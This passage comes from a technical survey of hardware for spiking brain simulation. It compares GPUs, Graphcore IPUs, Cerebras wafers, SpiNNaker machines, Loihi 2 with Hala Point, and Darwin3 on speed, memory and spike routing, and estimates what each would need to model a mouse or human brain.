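Software could raise the maximum simulation speed. NVIDIA's tools let a kernel keep running while its threads synchronise on the chip, or let a program submit a prepared sequence of kernels at once. Either would reduce the overhead of launching kernels, but the chain of dependent reads would remain. Senk's group doubts that smaller transistors alone will get GPUs to ten times real time, and expects this to require major progress in algorithms. They name the GH200 chips of the JUPITER supercomputer as the next hardware to try.

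### The macaque visual cortex on 32 GPUs

The launch limit matters less for bigger models, because each step contains far more work. The multi-area model of the macaque visual cortex represents each of 32 areas with one square millimetre of cortex at its natural density. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. NEST GPU has run it on 32 V100s with 16 GB of memory each, one area per GPU.

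The speed depends on how active the network is. In the state that best resembles a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest, bursts of activity spread between areas, and *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* reports 15.3 seconds of computing per simulated second. With weaker connections between areas, the network fires more steadily and quietly, and the same machine needed 6.5 seconds. NEST took 47.9 and 15.6 seconds for the two states on 32 nodes with two 64-core processors each, so the GPUs were about three times faster in the more realistic state. In 2025, Golosio and colleagues ran the model with revised software on the same number of V100s and found it 15.0 times slower than real time, almost the same as the earlier result.

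At that speed a step takes about 1.5 milliseconds, so the 10 microseconds spent on launches are negligible. Communication takes the most time, 8.0 of the 15.3 seconds. This includes the time that GPUs with less active areas spend waiting for those with more active ones, since all of them must finish a step together. NEST spent 29.7 seconds on communication because it distributes the neurons of every area across all its processors. This balances the load, but most spikes then have to cross the network. NEST GPU keeps each area on one GPU, so only spikes between areas have to cross it.

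Golosio's group cut network construction time from 686 seconds to 55.5 seconds by building the connections directly on the GPUs instead of in the host's memory. Simulating ten seconds of activity takes about 150 seconds, so with the older method, construction took longer than simulation in short experiments.

### Graphcore's IPU: memory beside every core

Graphcore's IPU has only on-chip memory, placed beside each of its 1,472 cores. Each core runs six threads, which can all follow different instructions, unlike a GPU's threads. *Intelligence Processing Units Accelerate Neuromorphic Learning* (2022) argues that this independence suits spiking networks, whose memory accesses are sparse and irregular, but it used the chip to train networks for machine learning. Schöfmann's group used the IPU for a biological model with individually stored synapses and delays.

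The main difficulty was getting spikes to the right cores. A neuron's 3,880 targets are scattered at random across the 5,888 cores of the four IPUs that hold the microcircuit, so its spikes may have to reach thousands of cores. If every core received every spike, each would need a table of where the synapses of each possible sender begin in its memory. At 14 bytes per sender, a table for 77,169 neurons takes 1.08 MB, but each core has only 639 kB of memory.

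The solution is to arrange the cores in a grid. In the fastest configuration the grid has 16 rows, called source groups, and 368 columns, called target groups. Each source group owns about 4,800 neurons and each target group about 210. Every neuron belongs to one group of each kind. The core where row 5 crosses column 100 stores only the synapses that lead from neurons in source group 5 to neurons in target group 100. A spike from a neuron in source group 5 then travels as follows:

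1. The core that updates the neuron notes that it has crossed the threshold.
2. A few cores in the middle of source group 5 gather all the group's spikes from this step into one compact list, with the number of spikes at the front.
3. The list goes to the 368 cores of row 5, one in each target group.
4. Each of these cores looks up the sender in its table and finds, on average, ten or eleven synapses. It adds their weights to its private copy of the target group's input buffer.
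5. The 16 cores of each target group add their copies together, which gives every neuron its complete input for the step.

The grid cuts the table from 77,169 senders to about 5,000, so it fits in 72 kB. Each core also looks up 1.5 spikes per step on average instead of 25. Because every core writes to its own copy of the buffer, no two cores write to the same slot. Within a core, each of the six threads handles different target neurons, so the program needs no atomic additions. All 16 cores of a target group are on the same chip, so the final summation doesn't use the slower links between chips.

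The number of source groups is a compromise. With only four, the tables don't fit in memory, and with 64 or more, the target groups grow so large that the copies of their buffers don't fit. More source groups also make the load less even, since each spike brings more synapses to fewer cores. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that with 16 groups, a thread handles 2.7 synapses in an average step but the busiest thread handles 18, which would rise to 38 with 92 groups. The busiest thread determines how long each step takes, because all cores wait for the slowest before they go on.

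The microcircuit ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so a day of biological time would take a little over an hour to simulate. The earlier record, set on a cluster of FPGAs, was 20 times. Each step took 4.4 microseconds, less than half the time GeNN's four kernel launches alone take. As is standard in these tests, the timing excludes sending spikes to the host computer, so an experiment that records everything would run somewhat slower.

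Building the lookup table took about 130 seconds, and compiling the model took 4 seconds. The user can save the results and reuse them, for instance to run the same network for longer. Switching to a new neuron model requires only a few seconds of recompiling, whereas an FPGA design often has to go through hardware synthesis again.

### Why more IPUs did not help

On eight IPUs the speed dropped to 15.6 times real time, or 6.4 microseconds per step. Doubling the cores halves the number of neurons each one updates, but updating was already the smallest part of the work. Spike delivery speeds up less than it could, because the average load per thread halves while the busiest thread's load probably falls by a smaller factor. Meanwhile, spikes have to reach twice as many cores on twice as many chips, and all the cores must synchronise several times in every step. For a network with so little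 computation, four IPUs, the fewest that could hold the model, were also the fastest. Schöfmann's group expects larger systems to help with models that have more arithmetic per neuron or mostly local activity.

Memory capacity is the harder limit. Four IPUs hold 299 million synapses, or about 75 million each. At that density, the macaque model would need about 320 IPUs, and a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 1.3 million. Even if synapses filled all the memory, leaving no room for tables, buffers or program code, the human brain would need about 750,000 IPUs.

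The figure of 1.3 million is also too low for the published scheme, because it assumes that tables and buffers take up the same share of memory as in the microcircuit. Every core keeps a table entry for each neuron in its source group and a buffer for each neuron in its target group, whether or not they are connected. By the study's memory equations, simulating 86 billion neurons on 1.3 million IPUs would require over 200 MB per core for tables and buffers, even with the best choice of groups. That is more than 300 times the memory each core has. Most connections in a real brain are local, so a revised scheme could leave out the many pairs of groups with no synapses between them, but this would be a new design and would depend on how well the brain's wiring could be divided among the chips.

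Models that learn by growing new synapses need extra memory on the IPU. Its compiler fixes the size of every array in advance, so these models have to reserve space for new synapses from the start. Schöfmann's group still considers them a promising use for the IPU, because they have to simulate days or weeks of biological time and the chip can generate random numbers in hardware.

### Wafer-scale chips

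Cerebras takes the same idea further by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At 7 bytes per synapse, one wafer could hold at most 6.3 billion synapses, or about twenty microcircuits. The macaque model would need at least four wafers and a human brain about 16,000.

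*Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) describes the wafer as a grid in which each core has 48 KB of memory and passes 32-bit messages to its four neighbours, one hop per clock cycle. Crossing from corner to corner takes about 1,900 hops. The IPUs took roughly 8,000 of their own clock cycles to simulate a whole step of the microcircuit, so a spike could cross the wafer well within that time if the links were free. Congestion might be a bigger problem than distance, since every spike has thousands of targets and all traffic passes from neighbour to neighbour.

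Cerebras's standard software is poorly suited to spiking simulations because its interface for PyTorch, the common machine-learning library, accepts sparse matrices only in dense form, with a mask that marks the zeros. For the microcircuit, the dense matrix would have 6 billion entries, and simulators for AI chips avoid using it. A spiking simulator would have to bypass this interface and manage the cores directly, as Schöfmann's group did on the IPU. No one has built one yet, so the case for wafers is based only on calculations like these.

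Supply may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028, in a deal worth more than 10 billion dollars. At roughly 23 kilowatts per machine, that is about 30,000 wafers, around twice the minimum needed to store a human brain's synapses. Demand for AI has led to production of these machines on a scale that brain research could hardly have paid for on its own.

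## SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2: many small processors in real time

The University of Manchester began the SpiNNaker machines and now develops them with TU Dresden. They also give every core its own memory, but their cores are ARM processors of the kind found in mobile phones. The machines are meant to run models in real time, as robots and live sensors require.

### Small cores and one packet per spike

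A SpiNNaker chip has 18 cores running at 200 MHz (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*). Each core has 32 kB of memory for its program and 64 kB for data, and all 18 share 128 MB of external memory, which holds the synapses. Ordinary C programs compute the neuron equations, so a researcher can change the neuron model or the learning rule without new hardware.

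SpiNNaker sends each spike in its own packet, whereas a supercomputer bundles spikes into large messages. The packet contains only a 32-bit key identifying the neuron that fired. A router on each chip looks up the key in a table and forwards the packet over some of the chip's six links to neighbouring chips, to some of the chip's own cores, or to both. The router can copy a packet to several destinations at once (multicast), so a spike with many targets crosses any shared part of their routes only once.

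Each SpiNNaker core starts a time step when its own timer fires, and spikes travel while other neurons are still updating. GPU and IPU cores, by contrast, wait for the slowest core in every step. SpiNNaker's design avoids the overhead of synchronising, but a core that falls behind cannot make the others wait.

The cores' timers must also stay synchronized. The 48 chips on a circuit board share a clock crystal, but the crystals on different boards run at slightly different speeds. Rhodes's group therefore had one core broadcast the time every two seconds, and the others corrected their timers to match. This kept the timers on 12 boards within 5 microseconds of each other.

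### The path of one spike

Rhodes's group used 17 bits of the key for routing, 9 bits for the slice of the population that the neuron belongs to, and 6 bits for the neuron's number within that slice. Suppose neuron 37 in slice 4 of a population fires:

1. The core that updates slice 4 finds the voltage above the threshold and sends a packet with the neuron's key.
2. The chip's router compares the key with the entries in its table. An entry can ignore some of the bits, so a single entry may cover a whole population. The router sends copies of the packet to the links and cores listed there.
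3. Routers on the following chips do the same, until the packet has reached every core that might hold a target.
4. A receiving core puts the key in a queue. When its turn comes, the core looks up the sender's population in a short table, which gives the place in external memory where the synapses from that population begin.
5. The synapses are stored in one row per sending neuron. With 64 neurons in a slice, the right row is number 4 × 64 + 37 = 293, and the core copies it into its own memory.
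6. Each 32-bit word in the row describes one synapse: its target, type, delay and weight. The core adds the weight to the target's input buffer, in the slot for that delay.

### The Manchester machine and its users

The largest machine built from these chips has run in Manchester since 2018 with over a million cores, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. At 18 cores per chip, that means at least 55,600 chips with about 7 TB of external memory. Each synapse takes 4 bytes, so this memory could hold up to 1.8 trillion synapses, six times the high estimate for a mouse brain.

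Users don't program the cores themselves. They describe the network in PyNN, a Python-based language that also works with NEST and other simulators. A PyNN script declares populations of neurons and the connections between them, with probabilities, weights and delays. Software on a host computer then prepares the run:

- **Partitioning** splits each population into slices small enough for one core.
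- **Placement** assigns the slices to cores. Rhodes's group started at one corner of the machine and spiralled outward.
- **Routing** chooses the paths between slices and fills in the routers' tables.
- **Loading** generates the synapse rows and copies them to the chips along with the programs.

These steps constrain each other. When van Albada's group moved the cortical microcircuit to SpiNNaker, they had to put at least 80 neurons on each core, because fewer per core would have required more entries than the routing tables could hold.

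GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen that hosts SpiNNaker2 hardware, warns users that they have no direct control of a board during a simulation and must wait until it ends to retrieve the results.

### Why the microcircuit first ran twenty times too slowly

SpiNNaker's designers planned for steps of 1 ms, which give a core 200,000 clock cycles to finish its work in real time. The microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 ms, which leave a core 20,000 cycles. Van Albada and colleagues had to allow 400,000 cycles per step for every core to finish reliably, which made the simulation 20 times slower than real time.

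SpiNNaker's results were about as accurate as those of NEST, even though it uses fixed-point arithmetic. This format represents every value as a whole number of equal small units and is less flexible than the floating-point format used by ordinary processors.

The time went on handling packets. A core had to process every spike that might concern its 80 neurons, and two features of the model multiplied the traffic:

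- Each neuron receives between 12,800 and 23,200 random background spikes per second, which stand for input from the rest of the brain. Separate cores generated them and sent each one as a packet.
- The input buffers covered only 16 steps, or 1.6 ms. Nearly half of the excitatory synapses have longer delays. Spikes for these synapses went to extra cores that held them for a while and then sent them on, so many spikes travelled twice.

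Together these added more than 300 packets per step on some cores. According to figures from Rhodes's group, the software of the time needed about 5 microseconds per packet, so the extra packets alone took about 1.5 ms to process, when the whole step should have lasted 0.1 ms.

Putting fewer neurons on each core would not have helped much. A cortical neuron has so many inputs that even a small group receives spikes from most of the network, so each core would still handle almost as many packets. Each packet would have the same fixed processing overhead but trigger fewer synaptic events on that core.

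### Reaching real time on the same chips

Rhodes and colleagues divided the work for each slice of 64 neurons among five cores on the same chip, instead of assigning it all to one. One core updates the neurons, one generates the background input, one handles inhibitory spikes, and two share the excitatory spikes, which are about twice as numerous. The routers send each packet only to the core responsible for its type and sender, so no core has to process all the spikes.

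The five cores exchanged data through the chip's external memory instead of sending packets, which removed the background spikes from the network. Moving the neurons off the synapse cores also freed enough memory for input buffers of 255 steps, so spikes with long delays no longer had to travel twice. A simpler lookup and other changes cut the time to handle each spike to 3.55 microseconds.

A real-time step of 100 microseconds then runs as follows:

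| Time (microseconds) | Neuron core | Synapse cores |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Reads the input for this step | Wait for spikes |
| 3–70 | Updates 64 neurons and sends their spikes | Process spikes as they arrive |
| 70–90 | Has finished | Process the remaining spikes |
| 90–100 | Has finished | Write the input for the next step to shared memory |

The microcircuit ran in real time, with ten seconds of model time taking ten seconds to simulate, and several runs lasted twelve hours. As of 2019, no other machine had simulated the model that fast, but Schöfmann and colleagues have since run it far faster on IPUs.

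This speed required many chips. The model occupied 404 of them, with 192 neurons on each, though its synapses would have fitted into the memory of ten. At that density, the million-core machine could run about 11 million neurons in real time, or a seventh of a mouse brain. A SpiNNaker chip is usually said to hold 16,000 neurons, over 80 times as many. Rhodes's group attributes the difference to the microcircuit having ten times as many synapses per neuron as the designers expected, and time steps a tenth as long.

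### How missed deadlines show

A SpiNNaker run can finish on time and still have lost spikes. The original software dropped packets when a receiving core stayed busy too long, and van Albada's group slowed their simulation until it produced no warnings and no dropped packets. In the real-time version, a synapse core discards any spikes still in its queue 10 microseconds before the end of each time step. It also records the largest number discarded in any one step, so a user can check for losses afterwards.

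Losses happen because the network's activity comes in waves. It produces about 17 excitatory spikes in an average step but up to 55 at a peak. One synapse core that Rhodes's group examined could process about 26 spikes per step, so it kept up in most steps but dropped a few spikes in the busiest ones.

Over ten seconds, the SpiNNaker simulation delivered 0.76 percent fewer synaptic events than NEST. A version with constant background current instead of random spikes delivered 2.98 percent fewer, but some of that difference may come from the input, because Rhodes's group compared it with a NEST run that had random input. The network's firing statistics still matched those from NEST well, though a model that depends on precise spike timing might be more sensitive to the losses.

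Rhodes and colleagues expect larger models to run in real time too if the machine has enough boards. They demonstrated real-time simulation only for this model, on 12 boards, and two of their measurements suggest that it could be harder for larger ones. For some populations, about half of the packets reaching a synapse core had no target there, and the core detected this only after doing much of the work of processing them. Sparse long-range connections in a larger model could increase that share. Each router also takes half a microsecond to pass a packet on, so a spike that crosses a hundred chips is in transit for half of a real-time step.

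### The SpiNNaker2 chip

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. SpiNNaker2 has the same area as the first chip, 102 square millimetres, but the move from a 130 nm to a 22 nm process made room for 152 cores instead of 18 and 19.8 MB of on-chip memory instead of 1.8 MB. Each core has 128 kB of its own memory and supports floating-point arithmetic. A chip can also have up to 8 GB of external memory.

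Several additions speed up work that the old cores did in software. Incoming keys go straight into a queue in memory without interrupting the processor. A circuit for exponentials and logarithms computes an exponential about five times faster than the core could, which helps with learning rules and detailed neuron models. Another circuit produces a 32-bit random number every clock cycle. A third can round numbers up or down at random, so that weight changes too small for the number format still add up on average. An accelerator for matrix multiplication, meant mainly for artificial neural networks, reached 4.56 trillion operations per second.

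Each core on the chip runs at either 150 MHz and 0.5 volts or 300 MHz and 0.8 volts, and can switch between these settings in every time step according to how many spikes have arrived. Scholze's group tested this with a network of 7,859 neurons that recognises hand gestures. At the high setting, the network ran in real time with 1 ms steps and used 1.02 joules. With automatic switching, it still ran in real time but used 0.74 joules, 28 percent less. At the low setting, it ran three times slower than real time and used 2.01 joules, because the whole chip had to stay on for longer.

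### What the measurements say about brain models

The measurements come from a single chip, and none used a brain model of realistic density. In a synthetic test with 1 ms steps, one core delivered up to 12 million synaptic events per second to 1,024 neurons. Multiplying by 152 cores gives the usual figures for the chip's capacity, 1.8 billion events per second and just over 150,000 neurons.

With 256 neurons per core, SpiNNaker2 delivered about 2.5 times as many events per core as an earlier study had measured on SpiNNaker. Scholze and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair. The SpiNNaker2 cores ran at a 50 percent higher clock speed, simulated a simpler neuron whose synaptic currents do not decay, and read 16-bit synapses from on-chip memory, while the SpiNNaker cores fetched 32-bit synapses from external memory.

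The microcircuit needs 960 million synaptic events per simulated second, and by this measure one chip could deliver nearly twice that in real time. But the chip could not store the synapses, because the software for spiking networks does not yet use the external memory. At 2 bytes per synapse, a cortical neuron's 3,880 synapses take up 7.8 kB, so a core can hold at most 16 neurons and the whole chip about 2,400.

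Support for external memory would remove that limit, but memory bandwidth would still restrict the simulation. The two memory interfaces can read at most 6.4 GB per second, and the microcircuit needs 6.7 GB per simulated second at 7 bytes per synapse. One chip could therefore run at most about one microcircuit in real time, or half of the 150,000 neurons, and only if the cores could keep up with 0.1 ms steps.

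SpiNNaker2 handles a missed deadline differently. A core that runs late finishes its step and starts the next one late, and it may assign newly arrived spikes to the previous step, so two runs of the same model may differ. The core can catch up later, and the software reports the missed deadline after the run. The routers also count dropped packets, so anyone evaluating a real-time result can ask for both records.

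### Installed machines

The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, at TU Dresden, has about 35,000 chips and 5 million cores in eight racks. *Deployment of the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Supercomputer* gave mid-2024 as the machine's planned completion date, but Scholze and colleagues write in 2026 that the software for running it at full scale is still in development.

SpiNNcloud, a Dresden company founded in 2021, sells smaller systems. In June 2025 it announced that its machine at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was running and could simulate 150 to 180 million neurons (SpiNNcloud, 2025). A system for THOR, a shared neuromorphic facility at the University of Texas at San Antonio, can simulate more than 393 million neurons, according to Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud* (2025). Leipzig University also has a SpiNNcloud system.

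In October 2026 the company installed a system called JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Sparxity (2026) announced the multi-million-dollar deployment and its change of name from SpiNNcloud on 28 October. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) gives the system's size as 656,640 cores, which is 90 boards of 48 chips, or one full rack.

The stated capacities appear to be the number of chips multiplied by 150,000 neurons. The table uses that figure to fill in what the announcements leave out:

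| Machine | Chips | Neurons at 150,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| TU Dresden | 35,000 | 5.3 billion |
| JUBIS, Jülich | 4,320 | 650 million |
| THOR, San Antonio | about 2,600 (inferred) | 393 million |
| Sandia | 1,000–1,200 (inferred) | 150–180 million |

None of these numbers is the size of a brain model that anyone has run. Each chip fits 2,400 neurons with cortical wiring and on-chip memory, so JUBIS would hold about 10 million, far fewer than a mouse brain has. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the claim that a SpiNNaker2 installation can run at least 10 billion neurons in real time, but that is nearly twice what even the Dresden machine would reach at full nominal capacity.

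Brain simulation is also no longer the company's main business. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* that the company has made more than 70,000 chips in three designs and will spend its new funding on chips for AI models that use only a small part of their network at a time.

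## TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and Hala Point: digital chips built around neurons

SpiNNaker simulates neurons in software on general-purpose cores. IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi 2 and Zhejiang University's Darwin3 do more of this work in dedicated digital circuits, which look up synapses, add weights and send spikes. These circuits waste little time and energy, but they limit how many inputs a neuron can have and how precise its weights can be.

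### How a neuron core works

Each chip is a grid of small cores, and each core keeps its neurons and their incoming synapses in its own memory. On Loihi 2, a spike is a short message that names a chip, a core and an entry in that core's memory. Wang and colleagues describe how the core handles it:

1. The core looks up the entry, which lists one or more target neurons, each with a weight and a delay.
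2. It adds each weight to the target's input buffer, in the slot for that delay.
3. In the time step when the slot falls due, a short program uses its contents to update the neuron's voltage.
4. If the voltage crosses the threshold, a second program sends messages to the entries that lead to the neuron's own targets.

Engineers call this design event-driven because steps 1, 2 and 4 take almost no work when the network is quiet, though the neurons still need an update in every time step. Loihi 2 has no shared memory, so a model fits only if every core can hold its share in its own memory.

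Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, list the limits of many neuromorphic chips, including these:

| | TrueNorth | Loihi 2 | Darwin3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 28 nm | Intel 4 (7 nm class) | 22 nm |
| Neuron cores | 4,096 | 128 | 575 |
| Neurons per core | 256 | up to 8,192 | up to 4,096 |
| Neurons per chip | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 2.35 million |
| Bits per weight | 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 16 |
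| Learning on the chip | none | programmable | programmable |

### TrueNorth and NorthPole

TrueNorth, which IBM presented in 2014, put a million neurons on a chip that used about 65 milliwatts. Each core stores its synapses as a grid of bits, with 256 rows for inputs and 256 columns for neurons. A bit is 1 if the input in its row connects to the neuron in its column. A spike arriving on a row reaches all the connected neurons at once. The chip has 268 million possible synapses.

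The grid takes up only 8 kB per core, but it limits each neuron to 256 incoming synapses (its fan-in). A neuron in the cortical microcircuit has about fifteen times as many. Wang's group calls TrueNorth's limit unrealistic and cites such constraints as one reason brain modellers turned to supercomputers and GPUs instead.

IBM's next chip, NorthPole, runs conventional neural networks. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model, each serving 28 users at once. NorthPole competes with GPUs for AI inference and has no direct use in spiking brain simulation.

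### Loihi 2

Intel introduced Loihi 2 in 2021 together with Lava, an open-source framework for programming it. Users write the neuron model as a small program in the chip's instruction set, with fixed-point arithmetic and access to a random number generator. This makes Loihi 2 more flexible than TrueNorth, which has a single built-in neuron model.

Spikes on the first Loihi chip were on-or-off signals, while those on Loihi 2 can also carry a whole number, according to MfgRobots' *Intel Launches Loihi 2*. This is unnecessary for most brain models, since biological spikes are all alike, but it helps with bookkeeping. For example, Wang's group sent the number to a counter to identify which neuron had fired.

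Loihi 2 can also change weights while a network runs. It supports spike-timing-dependent plasticity, including versions in which a reward signal controls the size of the change. The learning rules are programmable, but they can use only information available at the synapse and a third signal such as reward.

It is unclear whether Loihi 2 has a successor. TokenRing's *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026), a syndicated article, describes a Loihi 3 released in January 2026 with 8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses per chip. The article calls this an eightfold increase, but 64 billion is nearly 600 times Loihi 2's synapse capacity. Intel does not appear to have confirmed the chip, and researchers were still publishing new work on Loihi 2 in October 2026.

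### Fitting a fruit fly brain onto twelve chips

The most thorough test of Loihi 2 as a brain simulator is the fruit fly model that Wang's group ran at Sandia National Laboratories. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 15 million connections, which all have fixed weights and a delay of 1.8 ms. A few neurons have thousands of inputs, which made the model hard to fit into cores with 128 kB of synaptic memory each.

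The group tried two ways of storing the connections. In the first, each core stored a list of targets for every neuron that sent spikes to it. A spike then needed only one message per core, however many targets it had there, but the lists took up so much memory that some outlier neurons did not fit on any core. The group had to cap fan-in at 4,096, and the altered model took 20 chips.

In the second method, all of a neuron's inputs with the same weight share one entry. If 500 neurons each connect to a target with a weight of 1, they all send their messages to the entry "add 1 to this neuron". This let the complete wiring fit on 12 chips. The drawback is that each spike needs a separate message for every target, even when several targets are on the same core. The method still suits Loihi 2, which handles small messages well but has little memory, and it was also faster in preliminary tests.

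The method suits the fly model better than it would a cortical one. Inputs can share an entry only if both their weights and delays match, and fewer would match with realistic delays.

Even with sharing, each chip held only about 11,500 neurons, or 1 percent of its nominal capacity. The limit was now the size of the programs that send out a core's spikes, so much of the synaptic memory went unused.

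### What the accuracy check covered

Wang's group compared the chips with Brian 2, a standard simulator for ordinary processors, in an experiment on taste. They stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons at 150 spikes per second and recorded which other neurons responded. They averaged each neuron's firing rate over ten runs and compared it with the same neuron's rate in Brian 2.

Most firing rates agreed, but some neurons fired too often and another group fired too rarely. The researchers suspected two simplifications. They had clipped 1,091 stronger connections, or 0.007 percent of the total, because Loihi 2's 9-bit weights only range from −256 to 255. They had also fed the stimulus into the synaptic current, whereas the original model raised the voltage directly. To test this, they made the same two changes in STACS, another simulator for ordinary processors. Clipping reproduced the excess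 firing, the altered stimulus reproduced the deficit, and the two together matched the hardware results.

This is good evidence that the chips ran the intended model, at least for firing rates. But the experiment activated only about 0.3 percent of the brain's neurons, and comparing average rates cannot show whether individual spikes came at the right times.

### The hundredfold speedup

Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* says the fly model ran over 100 times faster than simulations on conventional hardware. Aimone, in *Is Neuromorphic Computing Ready to Deliver on Its Promise to Advance Neuroscience?*, gives the same figure for small connectomes in general. The measurements of Wang's group, which included Aimone, show that the speedup depends heavily on the network's activity and the time step. The table gives the computing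 time for one second of biological time:

| Average spikes per second per neuron | Brian 2 | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Speedup | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.42 s | 0.054 s | 82 | 0.012 s | 356 |
| 0.5 | 10.13 s | 0.189 s | 54 | 0.096 s | 106 |
| 2 | 10.16 s | 0.464 s | 22 | 0.333 s | 31 |
| 10 | 11.49 s | 1.75 s | 6.6 | 1.41 s | 8.1 |
| 20 | 12.02 s | 3.22 s | 3.7 | 2.63 s | 4.6 |
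| 40 | 13.99 s | 5.79 s | 2.4 | 4.80 s | 2.9 |

Loihi 2's speedup over the Brian 2 reference exceeds 100 only with 1 ms steps, when it computes a tenth as many steps as Brian 2. With 0.1 ms steps, the highest speedup is 82. The sugar experiment ran 19 times faster than real time, but at 10 spikes per second the chips ran slower than real time.

The chips slow down at higher spike rates because they have to handle more messages. At 10 spikes per second, 15 million connections require 150 million messages per simulated second, and at 40 spikes per second they require 600 million. Dividing these counts by the computing times shows that the 12 chips handle roughly 100 million messages per second of computing time. Brian 2's computing time rises far less with activity, because it spends most of that time on work that doesn't depend on spikes.

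Except for the sugar experiment, the rows in the table are load tests. Wang's group made the neurons fire at random and reduced the synaptic weights until the synapses had almost no effect. The chips carried the spike traffic of a busy brain, but the wiring did not determine the activity. All the timings exclude recording the spikes, which slows Loihi 2 considerably because the spikes must pass through slower processors on the chip.

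### Faster baselines

Processors can run this model faster than they do with Brian 2, a widely used simulator. Li (2026), in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, rebuilt the part of Brian 2 that runs the simulation and tested it on the fly's wiring. One simulated second took 0.84 seconds on 16 cores of a server processor and 0.77 seconds on an Apple M1 Ultra, a desktop chip. The neurons were highly active, averaging 28 spikes per second, with 463 million synaptic events in total.

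Based on the table above, Loihi 2 would need between 3.2 and 5.8 seconds for that much activity, or between 2.6 and 4.8 seconds with 1 ms steps. The comparison is rough, since all of Li's neurons were excitatory and the activity patterns differed. Still, it suggests that an ordinary desktop computer can simulate a busy network faster than 12 Loihi 2 chips, whose advantage is in quiet networks.

A single FPGA can also run a fly's nervous system. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, in 0.1 ms steps on a low-cost chip. The connections are stored in ordinary external memory, so even the neurons with the most inputs fit. When a neuron fires, the FPGA queues one short record and looks up the targets only after the 1.8 ms delay has passed, which cuts memory traffic by more than half. The simulation ran slightly faster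 than real time in all 2,000 tests in which the model's visual neurons received images of handwritten digits. It fell behind in 5 of 28 stress tests, most of them with unusually bright images.

The choice of baseline matters even more in a smaller experiment. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, put all 302 neurons of a roundworm on one Loihi 2 chip and measured a 1,211-fold speedup over the NEURON simulator, which ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small GPU computer, in its 15-watt mode. NEURON took 31 seconds to simulate 0.3 seconds of the worm's activity, but it also took 12 seconds to simulate two unconnected neurons, so much of the time went on overhead that had little to do with the worm. The test of accuracy was also narrow, because only two of the 302 neurons fired.

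### Hala Point, and how many it would take for a human brain

Hala Point, which Sandia received in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. It can reportedly run at full capacity 20 times faster than a human brain. Intel compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain, but says the machine is "not intended for neuroscience modeling".

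At full capacity, Hala Point has only 111 synapses per neuron, about as many as the fly. At the cortical microcircuit's 3,880 synapses per neuron, it would hold at most 33 million neurons, less than half as many as a mouse brain.

For a human brain with 100 trillion synapses, the basic calculation is short:

- 100 trillion ÷ 128 billion = 781.25, so 782 machines
- 782 × 2,600 watts = 2.0 megawatts

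The neurons alone would need only 75 machines, so the synapses determine the number.

These figures assume that Hala Point can hold 128 billion useful synapses, which is doubtful for a brain model. Rosen and colleagues report that each core has 192 kB of memory, so Hala Point's 140,544 cores have 27 GB in total, or less than two bits per synapse. Hala Point could hold 128 billion synapses only if each weight took a single bit or many synapses shared storage, as in the image-recognition networks that Loihi 2 also runs.

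A synapse with its own 9-bit weight, 13 bits to identify one of 8,192 neurons and 6 bits for the delay would take 28 bits. Even if such synapses filled all its memory, Hala Point would hold only 7.7 billion of them. The fly model, which actually ran, gives a third estimate. It had 1.25 million connections per chip, and at that density the whole machine would hold 1.4 billion.

| Basis | Synapses per machine | Machines for a human brain | Maximum power |
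|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's stated capacity | 128 billion | 782 | 2.0 MW |
| 28 bits per synapse | 7.7 billion | 13,000 | 34 MW |
| Density of the fly model | 1.4 billion | 69,000 | 180 MW |

A better mapping could improve on the fly model's density, since the chips had unused memory, but that density depended on fixed weights and a single delay. The calculation also leaves out the network between machines, the computers that control them, and cooling. If the brain model sent one message per synapse, as the fly model did, the network would have to carry 320 trillion messages per simulated second at the microcircuit's firing rate. The power estimate alone is not enough to calculate the energy per synaptic event, which also depends on how fast the machines run.

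### Darwin3 and Darwin Monkey

Darwin3 goes furthest in compressing connections. Its memory format has shortcuts for common patterns. For example, a neuron that connects to every neuron in a core needs a list of weights but no list of targets. For neurons with consecutive numbers, the chip stores only the first number and the count. Ma and colleagues calculate that these shortcuts increase a core's possible fan-in up to 4,096 times. The shortcuts save the most memory in artificial networks, because their layers connect in regular patterns. The measured wiring of a brain has fewer such patterns, so the gain would be smaller.

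Ma's group tested Darwin3 on recognising handwritten digits, objects and hand gestures. In one test, a network of about a thousand neurons, trained on the chip itself, recognised digits with 96 percent accuracy. These results show that the circuits and learning rules work, but not how well the chip would handle a brain model.

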